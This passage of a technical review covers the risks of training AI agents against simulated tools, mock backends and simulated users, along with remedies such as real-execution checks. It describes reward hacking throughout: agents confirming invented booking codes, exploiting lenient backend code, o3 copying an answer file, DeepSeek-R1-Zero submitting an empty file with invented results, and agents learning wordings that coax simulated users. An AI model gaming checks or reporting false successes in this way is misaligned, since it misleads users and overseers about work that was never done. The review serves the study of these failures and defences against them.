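The reward for such an agent depends on the true answer, which the developers know. The agent earns 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.9 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. An invented search result therefore helps only if it leads to the correct answer, though the agent may still learn to write fictional documents around facts it remembers. There is no such check on a flight change if the only record of it is a reply that the agent wrote.

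Fan and colleagues also exclude the self-written search results from the training update, a technique called masking. A successful attempt then makes the agent's queries, reasoning and answer more likely, but does not directly reinforce the search results. Masking improved performance for both models they tested it on. Training can still change the search results indirectly, because the same weights produce both the queries and the results.

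Training can collapse with a frozen simulator, even though the simulator can't drift towards easy replies. This happened after about 100 updates when Fan and colleagues had the untrained version of the model write the search results. The average score fell from 35.2% to 21.9% for one Llama model and from 43.1% to 22.4% for a larger one. The agent evidently benefits when its queries and the results change together. This could be because it gets better at recalling facts, or because the results adapt to its habits in ways that a search engine's would not.

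Tests with real search help decide between these explanations. Fan and colleagues replaced some or all of the self-written results with real ones, without further training. The scores are averages over six question sets.

| Model | Self-written results | Up to one real result | Up to three real results | All results real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2% | 40.0% | 41.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 41.6% | 35.5% | 40.2% |
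| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | 29.8% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2% | 38.0% | 47.9% | 46.8% |

Three of the four agents clearly improved when given real search results, so what they had learned was not limited to documents they wrote themselves. Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the four at self-search, got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that real documents differed too much from the ones it was used to writing.

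They also trained agents without the true answers, rewarding an answer if it matched the one the agent gave most often over many attempts. These agents came to rely too heavily on their own knowledge, usually picking a candidate answer and running a single search to confirm it. Training also collapsed more often. Real search results lowered the score of Llama-3.2-3B by 1.6 points, whereas they had raised it by up to 6.7 points after training with true answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, they lowered the score by 0.6 points, compared with a gain of up to 7.0 after training with true answers.

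The comparison suggests that a reward based on an agent's own output can make the agent less able to use outside information. But these agents had trained on the test questions, without the answers, and their overall scores were higher than before, so the comparison doesn't show that they had learned false answers.

### Acting and simulating for the same reward

EnvACE extends the idea from search to tools in general. One model writes a tool call as the agent, writes the reply as the tool, then reads that reply and chooses its next call. Xu and colleagues call this world rehearsal. Unlike self-search, their training method reinforces the replies as well as the actions.

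Every output in an attempt receives the same reward *R*, which depends on whether the task succeeded. The advantage is

*A* = *R* − μ<sub>role</sub>

where μ<sub>role</sub> is the average reward of all outputs in the same role, taken over a group of attempts at the task. The formula has no term for whether a simulated reply matches what the real tool would return.

Suppose the agent tries an invented booking code in four attempts, the group size that Xu and colleagues use. In three attempts it writes the correct reply, that no such booking exists, and fails the task. In the fourth it writes a confirmation, and the judge counts the task as a success. If all attempts have the same length, the average reward is 0.25, so the false confirmation gets an advantage of +0.75 and each correct error message gets −0.25. Training then makes the agent more likely to use an invented code and to confirm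 one. Unlike a fixed simulator, this one can therefore become more lenient with every update.

Whether this happens depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues train on the data from CM2 and use a separate, larger model to judge the attempts, so the agent can't award its own score. But if a checklist question is about what a tool returned, the agent may be able to satisfy it with a reply it wrote itself.

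The instructions for the simulating role require formal checks of each call, much like Gecko's, but an invented booking code would pass them. Xu and colleagues also present these instructions for use after training, and an instruction can't guarantee honest replies if training rewards the model for departing from it.

Their experiments don't test this risk directly. One experiment used separate models for the agent and the simulator, and scored 35.5% on τ²-Bench, compared with 36.7% for the shared model and 31.2% for standard GRPO. The result supports sharing the weights, but provides little evidence about whether the simulator learns to give easy replies, since two separate models could also learn to cooperate on a false success. More informative experiments would exclude the simulated replies from the training update, as in self-search, or compare them with real replies as training proceeds.

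EnvACE raised Qwen3-8B's score from 30.0% to 36.7% on τ²-Bench, from 44.0% to 46.0% on the broad test of function calling, and from 11.4% to 16.0% on VitaBench, which covers services such as food delivery and travel. The τ²-Bench score fluctuated during training but was highest at the end. These results are encouraging but indirect evidence that the agent did not mainly learn to make its own tasks easy. If it had, its scores on these outside tests should have stalled or fallen.

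Xu and colleagues also used the trained model as a simulator for planning. Before acting in the test environment, the agent rehearsed each task twice in the simulator and wrote itself a recommendation. Its average on two tests rose from 36.7% to 40.9% with the trained model as simulator, but only to 36.8% with the untrained Qwen model. The figures come from single runs, but they suggest that the trained simulator had not learned to approve everything, since that should have made it less useful for planning than the untrained one.

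In one EnvACE example, a customer asks to change a flight on a basic economy ticket, which the rules forbid. The agent rehearses the change, predicts that it would fail, and looks up the reservation instead. Two other agents attempt the change and fail the task. One selected example can't show how often EnvACE predicts failures correctly, but it shows that training for success had not stopped the model from simulating a refusal.

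## Lenient mock code and inconsistent state

A mock backend avoids state drift, but any mistake in its code is present in every rollout. If the code for changing a flight lacks a check, a policy that discovers this by chance can exploit it every time.

### One request, two tables

Suppose the airline's mock backend has a table of bookings and a table of free seats. Ana wants to move from Tuesday's flight to Thursday's, which has one free seat. The agent finds two Tuesday bookings, Ana's and Ben's. It changes both instead of working out which is Ana's.

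The function that changes a flight doesn't check whether the booking belongs to the customer. It writes the new day in the bookings table but doesn't update the seats table. It then returns "Flight changed" regardless of what happened earlier.

| Record | Before | After, in the mock backend | After, in a correct backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's booking | Tuesday | Thursday | Thursday |
| Ben's booking | Tuesday | Thursday | Tuesday |
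| Free seats on Tuesday | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Free seats on Thursday | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A correct backend would reject a change to Ben's booking. In the mock backend, the careless agent gets Ana onto the Thursday flight every time, while a careful agent sometimes picks the wrong booking. If the final check covers only Ana's booking, training will favour the careless agent.

The seat fault would matter even if the function checked for a free seat, because the count stays at 1 however many passengers the function moves. The fixed reply does no harm here because both changes went through, but it would also report a change for a code that doesn't exist.

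Some checks would catch these faults and others would not:

| Check | Detects the change to Ben's booking | Detects the wrong seat counts |
|---|---|---|
| Test call with Ana's code, looking only at the reply | No | No |
| Test call with another customer's code | Yes | No |
| Rule that booked and free seats must add up to the plane's capacity | No | Yes |
| Final check that Ana flies on Thursday | No | No |
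| Comparison with a target state from a correct backend | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with a target state from the same faulty backend | Yes | No |

The last row matters because developers may produce the target state by running the correct calls in the mock backend. The target then contains the backend's errors, so the comparison can't reveal them.

### How developers test generated backends

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write each backend as a Python class, with the records as attributes and the tools as methods. The models infer what kind of application each existing task needs, plan that application's data, rules and tools, and then write the code. The average backend has about 19 tools and between four and five rules.

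Song and colleagues tested each backend by having one language model make 100 calls without seeing the code. Some calls were deliberately invalid, such as a request to delete a file that didn't exist. A second model read the source code, the reply and the changes to the records, and judged whether the tool had behaved properly. The researchers kept a backend if at least 85% of the calls passed, which left 191.

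Invalid calls are the right way to test for missing checks, but an average score over 100 calls can hide a missing check. Each tool gets about five calls. If half of them are invalid, a tool that accepts every invalid call fails fewer than three tests, and the backend still scores about 97%. A backend with five such tools would still score just above the threshold. Requiring a minimum score for each tool would be stricter.

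To define the reward, a language model breaks the task into conditions and writes a function that tests each one on the final records. The agent's reward is the share of conditions that the final records meet. This method accepts any route to the right result, but it ignores records that no condition mentions, such as Ben's booking. An agent that does nothing also gets credit for any condition that already held at the start.

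Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, built a larger collection of 1,000 backends, called AWM. Each backend has ten tasks and, on average, about 2,000 lines of code. A language model writes the tasks first, then a database, sample data, tools and checking code. Wang and colleagues run each component, and if it fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. The model needs 1.13 attempts on average.

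This procedure finds code that crashes, but a function with a missing permission check still runs without crashing. To save money, Wang and colleagues also accept error rates of up to 10% at each stage. They leave out login details and assume that the user has already logged in, because people usually handle that step themselves. This is reasonable, but it gives the tools less information for checking who may change what.

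AWM's checking code compares the database before and after the attempt, and a language model then makes the final decision from that comparison and the transcript. Wang and colleagues don't rely on the code alone because a generated backend can time out or update its records incompletely, and a rigid check would then give the wrong result. The model can also attribute a failure to the environment instead of the agent.

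### Was the program or the judge wrong?

In AWM, as mentioned earlier, a program and a language model judge disagreed on 1,147 of 1,152 rollouts. Mao and colleagues took these rollouts from three tasks, 384 from each, and both the program and the judge nearly always gave every attempt at a given task the same label. The figure therefore amounts to about three disagreements, each repeated hundreds of times, and is weak evidence that either one was useless.

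In one task, the judge wrongly accepted registrations that clashed with an existing booking, while the program correctly rejected them. In another, the program wrongly required a change to the database, although the goal had already been met before the agent started. Mao and colleagues don't explain the third.

The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model that used database queries, so the result doesn't measure how well Wang and colleagues' own judge works. But it does show that neither a program nor a language model can be trusted by itself. When the two disagree, a developer has to read the task to find out which is wrong.

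### Rules in the database

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, argue that developers should put rules in the database instead of the tool functions. If changing a flight, upgrading a seat and cancelling a booking are separate functions, each needs its own check that the booking belongs to the customer, and one omission creates a gap. A database constraint or trigger applies to every change to a table, whichever tool makes it. (A trigger is code that the database runs automatically when a row is added or changed.)

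In LOGIGEN, a language model writes the company's policy, then the tables, then the triggers. Some triggers run before a change and reject it if it breaks a rule. Others run afterwards and update related tables, which could keep the seat counts right. Another model compares each stage with the one before, and the database software has to accept the code.

The argument is sound where the danger is a forgotten copy of a rule. But a language model still writes the triggers, and a fault in a rule's only copy affects every tool. The business-travel database that Zeng and colleagues print as an example has at least three such weaknesses:

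- **Manager approval.** Some expensive flights need a manager's approval. A trigger checks that the approver is an active manager and not the traveller, but only if the approval record names an approver, and new records don't. An agent that changes the status to "approved" and names nobody passes every check, and another trigger then issues the ticket.
- **Three flights per trip.** A trigger compares a stored count with the limit, but no trigger raises the count when the agent adds a booking. The database recounts only when a booking's status changes.
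- **Prices.** The database has no list of available flights, so the agent supplies the flight code and the price. It can avoid the approval rule by entering a lower price.

The tools' code might close some of these gaps. Zeng and colleagues don't report that any agent used the gaps, but they do report that an agent learned to exploit the language model playing the user.

A 32-billion-parameter model learned useful skills from training on LOGIGEN's tasks. Its score on τ²-Bench, the customer-service test, was 62.7% after a first round of fine-tuning and 79.5% after reinforcement learning. But none of the experiments replaces the triggers with function checks, so it's unclear how much the triggers contributed.

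### Comparing the whole database

LOGIGEN's final check compares every table with a target state. The difference between two states *s* and *s*′ is

DIFF(*s*, *s*′) = Σ<sub>T</sub> | rows(*T*, *s*) △ rows(*T*, *s*′) |

where *T* runs over the tables and △ picks out the rows that appear in one state but not the other. The comparison leaves out timestamps and automatically numbered identifiers. An attempt succeeds only if the difference is zero. If the agent also moves Ben's booking, the difference is 2, because his Tuesday row is missing and there is an extra Thursday row. The check catches this side effect although nobody listed it in advance.

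Zeng and colleagues also use the difference to score individual steps. A step's advantage falls if it moves the records further from the target or if a trigger rejects it, even when the whole attempt succeeds. In their tests, this worked better than standard GRPO for both model sizes.

Two language models, one playing a client and the other a consultant, produce the target state by carrying out a task in the backend. This guarantees that the target can be reached, but any faults in the backend carry over to it. The target also records only one acceptable outcome.

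In the printed example, an executive wants a spare business-class flight for under $500 and a spare hotel room for around $250. The task description deliberately omits the flight code, and many flights would satisfy the request. The target state contains only one booking, with one code and one price, so an agent that books a different flight that meets the request fails. A better check for such tasks might set conditions for the new bookings and require all other records to match exactly.

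Anthropic described a related case in its November 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5. In a simulated airline task from τ²-Bench, a customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's rules forbade. The model first upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights, which the rules allowed for the higher class. The benchmark scored this as a failure because its reference answer was a refusal.

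This was an evaluation, so it doesn't show that training taught the model to look for such routes. The route also earned no reward, so it wasn't simulator exploitation. Anthropic considered the solution legitimate, though it noted that finding ways around intended limits could count as reward hacking in other contexts. If a real airline would allow the upgrade and the change, the result was a false failure, and training on this check would teach an agent to turn away customers it could help. If the airline would object, the tools were too lenient and the final check prevented a false success.

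### When the flaw is the only way to succeed

The AWM task whose goal had already been met shows how a broken task can reward bad behaviour. An honest agent checks the records, reports that there is nothing to do, and fails because the program requires a change. The agent can earn the reward only by making an unnecessary change that satisfies the program.

In a working task, the exploit competes with honest attempts that sometimes succeed. If the task is broken so that honest attempts always fail, the exploit is the only behavior that earns reward, even if it is rare.

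Such tasks are easy to create by accident, according to *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why language models keep hacking their rewards. It cites audits of two well-known tests. Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI found that 18.8% of the tasks it audited in the coding test SWE-bench Verified checked for features the description didn't mention. Neither audit involved simulated tools or training, but both suggest that careful developers miss many broken tasks.

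The essay also points out that many impossible tasks offer no reward for giving up. If an environment has no simulated user, the agent has nobody to tell that it is stuck. Training can then reinforce only persistence, including attempts to get around the grader. The essay presents this as a guess about how current models came to behave as they do, without direct evidence from their training.

It is unclear how many generated tasks are impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6% of AWM's tasks, and another 13.7% exceeded the limit of 20 steps. The remaining roughly 24% could include broken tasks as well as ordinary mistakes by the agent. Developers can reduce the risk of impossible tasks by requiring a working solution before they use a task, as LOGIGEN does when it produces the target state. They should also read that solution, because it could depend on a flaw.

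### Hardening the environment

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how much a safer environment reduces cheating. He gave 13 models real tools (a command line, Python and file access) and tasks such as analysing server logs. The models could find shortcuts in the files around the task and in the way programs checked the work. Thaman writes that he planted no exploits and followed common practice, although the standard environment did contain decoy files and data meant for the grader.

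In one task, the model had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a file with the answers in a neighbouring folder and copied them using two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and saw that the program required a trained model but never opened it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero then submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented results.

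Thaman then tried four defences, separately and together:

| Environment | Attempts with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that the agent must carry through its work | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| No access to the grader's data | 4.1% |
| Stricter grading outside the agent's reach | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The defences hardly affected the task success rate, which was 83.2% in the standard environment and 82.8% with all four defences. If each defence had removed the same share of exploits regardless of the others, 1.3% of attempts would still have contained an exploit, so the defences seem to cover different shortcuts.

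These results are from evaluations of finished models, so they don't show what would happen if a model trained in the hardened environment. Training could make the few remaining exploits more common. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, and their benchmark results hint indirectly at the effect of training. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from that base, used exploits in 13.9% of attempts, compared with 0.6% for V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

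Developers of mock backends can use the same defences to keep the agent away from the target state and the checking code. These defences would not stop the airline agent from changing Ben's booking, because it does so through an ordinary tool call. To prevent that, the developers have to add the missing ownership check and test it with another customer's booking code.

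## Learning one simulator's habits, and training against varied or adversarial ones

A correct backend won't confirm an invented booking code, but many agents also have to talk to a customer, and in training a language model usually plays the customer. If one way of asking a question reliably gets a helpful answer from that model, training will favour it, even if it wouldn't work on anyone else. This can happen even when all the model's answers are true.

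### True answers that a customer might not give

Suppose Ana wants a Thursday flight and an aisle seat, and will pay at most $50 extra. The model playing Ana has all three requirements in its prompt. The agent asks for every requirement before it searches, and the simulated Ana lists all three. The backend books the right seat, and the final check correctly gives full marks.

A real customer might mention only the day she wants to travel, and realize she wants an aisle seat only when the agent offers her a window seat. If the simulated customers in training always listed all their preferences upfront, the agent had no reason to learn to show customers their options before booking, so it may book the window seat without asking.

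Running the real tool shows whether a simulated tool's reply was wrong. A simulated user's replies can't be checked this way, because nobody can exactly replay a conversation with a real person. Researchers therefore often test the agent with a different simulated user. If the agent does much worse, it has probably learned something that works only on the first one.

Some simulated users are helpful to the point of error. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, report that models prompted to play users tend to accept wrong work and reveal the correct answer too early, and that agents learn to take advantage of this. They also prove a limit on the damage. If δ<sub>i</sub> is the simulator's error at turn *i* of a conversation with *H* turns, and each turn earns a reward of at most *R*<sub>max</sub>, then

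|*J*<sub>real</sub>(π) − *J*<sub>sim</sub>(π)| ≤ *R*<sub>max</sub> × Σ<sub>i</sub> (*H* − *i*) δ<sub>i</sub>

where *i* runs from 0 to *H* − 1. Early errors count most because they can affect the reward at every later turn. If the error is the same at each turn, the limit grows with the square of the conversation's length, whereas the earlier bound, *He*, grew only in proportion to it. The reason is that *He* assumed a single reward at the end. Wang, Yuan and colleagues also score only the agent's final answer when they train, so for their own agents the slower growth applies.

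The essay *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* goes further, predicting that if some message would coerce the simulated user into cooperating, reinforcement learning at a large enough scale will find it, even if no person would respond the same way. The essay gives no measurements to support this. The prediction can hold only if the policy sometimes writes such a message by chance, because an algorithm can't reinforce a message the policy never writes.

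### The same user at two temperatures

LOGIGEN provides the most direct test because its reward comes from a real database and the simulated user can't award a false success. The simulated user can affect the result only through what it tells the agent and when it ends the conversation.

Zeng and colleagues trained two agents from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on part of the LOGIGEN tasks, without the usual preliminary fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the user, at a temperature of 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. They then tested both agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

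Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely next word. If a word has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p*<sup>1/T</sup>. Suppose the agent can word a question in two ways, and the simulated user's reply can begin with only two words, one leading to a full answer and the other to a vague one. At temperature 1, the first wording gets a full answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. At temperature 0.1, the figures become 98% and 2%. This larger gap makes training favour the first wording much more strongly.

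| Temperature of the training user | Reward during training | Tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Higher, and rose faster | Stayed high | Retail score peaked around steps 600 to 700, then fell sharply |
| 1.0 | Lower | No decline | Stable or improving, and eventually the better of the two |

The low-temperature agent's scores held steady with DeepSeek, the customer simulator it had trained with, so it had not lost ability in general. Zeng and colleagues call the problem "user-simulator hacking". They attribute it to the agent learning wordings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek but got less from GPT-4.1.

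That explanation fits the results, but Zeng and colleagues don't identify any such wording. The agent may simply have lost skills that it rarely needed in training. A simulated user at temperature 0.1 behaves in much the same way every time, so the agent seldom meets a customer who gives details one at a time or changes her mind. The higher training reward doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a predictable customer is easier to serve either way.

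To separate the two, researchers could collect the questions that the agent asks more often late in training than at its peak, reword them without changing their meaning, and put both versions to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek gave fewer details in reply to the reworded questions, the agent had been relying on the wording. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports this kind of evidence about a simulator that learned to raise its grades. Besides praising itself, the simulator repeated key terms from the grader's prompt.

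LOGIGEN's main result, 79.5% on τ²-Bench, may overstate the agent's ability. Zeng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user in both training and testing, while several rival methods in their comparison had GPT-4.1 as the user. As the temperature experiment showed, an agent's score can stay high with the training user while falling with another. However, the main agent was trained at temperature 1.0, the setting at which the score held up with GPT-4.1.

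### Simulator collapse

*One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) calls the same pattern "simulator collapse". A language model often has one dominant kind of reply and rarely gives any other, which is called mode collapse. An agent trained against such a model settles on a few strategies that exploit the dominant reply, and does poorly with unfamiliar simulators and real people.

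If this is right, raising the temperature has limited effect. A reply with a probability of 99% still appears 99 times out of 100 at temperature 1.0. Verbalized Sampling, the first remedy Yu and colleagues propose, has the simulator list possible replies with a probability for each, then draws one. A model that would almost never play a curt customer on its own can still include a curt reply in the list. The method requires no further training of the simulator.

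The second remedy, Co-Training, trains the agent with a population of simulators that are also learning, so the agent can't adapt to one fixed simulator.

They tested both remedies on a persuasion task, on τ²-Bench and on CooperBench, a test of cooperation. Compared with training against a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9%, and Co-Training by up to 14%. A study with real people found a similar improvement, so the evidence is stronger than LOGIGEN's, which came from two test users that were both language models. The agents also kept a wider range of strategies than agents trained against a single simulator, whose range had narrowed during training.

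### Making the simulated user more like a person

Variety helps only if it includes what real users do. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, first measured how much simulated users differ from real ones. They tested one agent, based on GPT-5.5, on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and varied who played the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading commercial models. Two small Qwen models without special training made the tasks harder than real people did, lowering success by 15 to 16 points. With simulators built for the purpose, the agent's success rate stayed within 10.3 points of its rate with real people.

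MIMESIS is a simulator of this kind, and one version has 9 billion parameters. Phan and colleagues trained it on human conversations, including some in which people had recorded why they sent each message. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 awkward habits found in those records, such as hiding a criterion, gradually shifting the goal and refusing to clarify.

One agent trained against a frozen MIMESIS simulator and another against GPT-5.5, using the same algorithm. Both were then tested in eight environments with nine other models playing the user. Five were large commercial or open models, and four were small purpose-built simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

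A further experiment used the private thoughts that the simulator writes before each message. Another model turned them into short notes on how the agent could have replied better, and training gave more weight to words that the agent would have been more likely to choose after reading the note. The average rose again, to 31.1, with gains of 0.2 to 2.6 points across the nine users, even though notes based on one simulator's thoughts could have fitted the agent more closely to that simulator.

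These results show that the choice of simulator matters, but they don't show that the weaker agent learned tricks specific to GPT-5.5. If it had, it should have done unusually well with GPT-5.6, the most closely related test user. Its score with GPT-5.6 was 26.9, close to its average and slightly below its score with two of the small simulators. It is more likely that the agent was weaker because GPT-5.5 was too cooperative in general and gave it little practice with difficult people. These agents were not tested with real people.

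Suh and colleagues show more clearly which changes to a simulated user help most. Besides the study with 283 people, they compared their assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist. A win means the trained assistant met more checklist items than the untrained one, with allowance for ties.

| Simulated user in training | Underlying model | Wins against the untrained assistant |
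|---|---|---|
| Role-play from a prompt | Qwen2.5-14B | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | Qwen2.5-14B | 59.9% |
| Role-play with random personas | Qwen2.5-14B | 61.3% |
| Role-play with random personas | Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| Role-play with random personas | Qwen3-32B | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | Qwen2.5-14B | 68.4% |
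| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | Qwen2.5-32B | 75.0% |

Random personas, such as an impatient user, helped somewhat. But even the smallest simulator fine-tuned on real messages produced a better assistant than the largest role-playing one. Assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse when the fine-tuned simulator replaced those users, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did well with both kinds. For mathematics and coding, however, results did not differ significantly between the simplest role-playing user and the fine-tuned one. Tool-using agents may therefore benefit less from a fine-tuned simulator when the task is fully specified from the start.

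A larger user simulator doesn't necessarily train a better tool-using agent either. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a small Qwen agent trained on τ²-Bench's retail tasks with a user simulated by a model of either 20 or 120 billion parameters. After eight epochs, both versions of the agent scored 44.1% when tested with the larger user model. Averaged over both user models, their scores differed by 1.5 points. Each version was trained only once, so the experiment can't show whether either has a small advantage.

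### What each remedy varies

The remedies differ in which habits they can break:

| What varies | Habit that this can break | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | Relying on one exact reply | A mistake in nearly all of the model's replies |
| Simulator model | Relying on one model's habits | A mistake that all the models make |
| Tool errors and interfaces | Expecting every call to work and every tool to have a clear name | A false confirmation after an invalid call |
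| An opponent's choices | Any weakness that the opponent finds | Leniency, if the opponent earns its reward when the agent fails |

ZeroSearch raises the share of noisy documents over time. This belongs in the same category as the tool errors, although it makes the results progressively worse instead of varying them at random.

### Randomising tools and their errors

Robotics researchers often randomise friction, weight and lighting in their training simulations so that the real world resembles one more variation. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), also titled *When Simulation Lies*, applies this method, called domain randomisation, to tool use.

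Researchers took 199 tasks from existing tests and altered them in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure in real software or a published study. Some changes put typing errors in the user's request or add a second tool with the same name. Others give the right tool a misleading description or make the first call fail with a timeout or server error. Across 21 models, changes to the wording of requests and descriptions lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Misleading information about the tools lowered it by roughly 40%, and failed calls by roughly 30%.

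Zhou and colleagues adapted an existing training recipe called ToolRL, which applies GRPO to a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. They replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with disturbed ones, using 16 of the 22 kinds of disturbance. They left out failed calls because the examples are fixed text, with no tool to return an error.

The resulting model kept about three-quarters of its normal accuracy when disturbed. Compared with the original ToolRL model, it closed about 27% of the gap caused by misleading information, and about the same share of the gap caused by failed calls, which it had never seen in training. If failed calls lowered a model's accuracy by 30 points, closing 27% of the gap would recover about eight. Accuracy on undisturbed tasks was nearly the same, at 64.3% against 63.8%.

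Zhou and colleagues suggest that training made the model more willing to try again after a failure. In their test, the first call always fails, and the model gets full credit if it then retries with the correct tool, even when the error is a refused login, which a real service would probably repeat. An agent trained on this test could learn to resend every failed call once, whatever the cause. Developers who add errors to a simulator should therefore vary when the errors occur and whether a retry helps.

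The experiment provides little evidence about simulator exploitation, because the model earned its training reward by naming the right tool and parameters and had no simulated tool to exploit. The experiment also did not test whether random variation in a simulator's replies would stop an agent from learning to use invalid booking codes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* does inject errors into live simulated rollouts, but the effect of those errors alone is unknown.

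### Opponents that search for weaknesses

Random variation spends much of its effort on cases that the agent already handles. An opponent could concentrate on those where it fails.

LOGIGEN contains a simple version of this idea. The language model that fills its databases starts them close to a limit. If a rule allows *N* bookings, the database begins with *N* − 1, so the agent can add one but not two. The model also adds plausible wrong options, and some tasks include a stubborn customer or one with false beliefs. Every task can still be solved. The agents improved with this training, but the results don't separate the effect of the awkward starting points from the rest of the method.

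Other researchers search for difficult users automatically. Phan and colleagues describe Persona Policies, a method by Chopra and colleagues that looks for human-like ways for a user to behave that leave the task unchanged. Training on the resulting conversations made agents more robust, so there is evidence that such searches help in training as well as evaluation, although this method varies only the user and not the tools.

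Leaving the task unchanged is important. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out that simple adversarial search fails in cooperative tasks, because the agents learn to sabotage the task and learning stops. A simulated customer rewarded whenever the airline agent failed could refuse to give her name, so every attempt would fail and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. A simulated customer that shared the agent's reward could instead learn to make the task easy, which is the same danger as in EnvACE. Lauffer and colleagues' method tries to keep adversarial agents rational. For a simulated customer, that would mean being difficult only in ways that could serve some goal of her own.

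MIMESIS has a more concrete safeguard. Its simulator may withhold only information that the customer has, and any impossible request it makes must conflict with a written rule. The agent can therefore still respond correctly, by asking again for the information or by refusing the request.

Unsolvable tasks are common even without an opponent. According to *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in a set of web environments written by language models could be solved within a step limit. Three rounds of checking and repair raised this to 90.7%. Agents trained in the unrepaired environments did poorly because the environments caused many of their failures.

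An opponent that picks tasks by how often the agent fails would make this worse. Suppose the agent solves 60% of the solvable tasks. In the unrepaired set, impossible tasks would account for about 73% of its failures, so the opponent would mostly choose those. After the repairs, they would account for about 20%. Concentrating on impossible tasks would waste training or, as in the broken AWM task, reward only exploits.

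In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), the opponent is instead a program called a critic, which searches for places where the simulator is wrong. The simulator then learns from new data about those places. In a small example, an agent has to cross a plane through a narrow passage where a strong wind pushes it down. The first simulator, trained on random movements, got the wind wrong. The critic directed training to the passage, and the final simulator reproduced the wind accurately.

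This kind of search could uncover leniency about booking codes, since it doesn't depend on the agent failing. But the experiments involve control problems rather than language agents, and in some of them the researchers could sample the real environment from chosen states. A developer could do the same with a reference program, but hardly with a live booking service.

### When several simulators share a mistake

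Training with several simulators works best if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, behaviour A succeeds 50% of the time, while shortcut B really succeeds 10% of the time but passes in a lenient simulator 70% of the time. Suppose a fraction *q* of attempts use lenient simulators and the rest use accurate ones. B's average simulated success is then

0.7*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.6*q*

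This exceeds 50% only if *q* is greater than two-thirds. With one lenient simulator out of three, A scores higher on average and training discards the shortcut. If all three are lenient in the same way, B becomes more common exactly as it would with a single lenient simulator.

The calculation assumes that the agent can't tell the simulators apart. Language models have recognisable styles, so an agent could learn to use the shortcut only when the replies resemble the lenient simulator's. A test with an unfamiliar simulator might then miss the problem, because its replies wouldn't prompt the agent to use the shortcut.

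Language models from different companies share some errors. All three commercial models that Phan and colleagues tested in the role of customers made the tasks easier than real people did, by 19 to 21 points. An agent trained with one of them and tested with another could keep its score and still do worse with real customers. Simulated tools may have the same problem if several models tend to confirm any plausible booking code. Adding more such models wouldn't reveal the error, but running even a fraction of the attempts in the real tool could.

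## Checking simulated episodes by real execution

A developer who can run the real tool, or a program that imitates it exactly, can use it to counter a simulator's errors in three ways. The developer can run some rollouts entirely in the real tool. In a replay check, the developer runs a rollout in the simulator, then repeats the recorded actions in the real tool and corrects only the reward. The developer can also start a simulation from a recorded real situation and stop it after a few steps.

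Suppose the airline agent invents a booking code. In a real rollout, the airline's system returns an error, and the agent can still look up the right code. With a replay check, the agent reads a false confirmation before the check runs, but it then loses the reward. A short continuation might start from a real list of bookings that the simulator can compare the code with.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves | Cost |
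|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rollouts in the real tool | Replies and rewards | Errors in the rollouts that stay simulated | A real call for every action, while the agent waits |
| Replay check | Rewards | False replies that the agent has already read | About as many real calls per checked rollout, and a way to reset the tool |
| Short continuation | Errors that build up over many steps | A false reply in any single step, or a wrong final verdict | A stock of recorded real rollouts |

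### Mixing real and simulated rollouts

Mao and colleagues compared several mixtures of real and simulated attempts for the online shop. Each update used 16 groups of eight attempts, and each group ran entirely in the shop program or entirely in the simulator. The table gives the share of 200 test tasks on which the agent earned the full score after 150 updates.

| Schedule | Real groups, of 2,400 | Success |
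|---|---|---|
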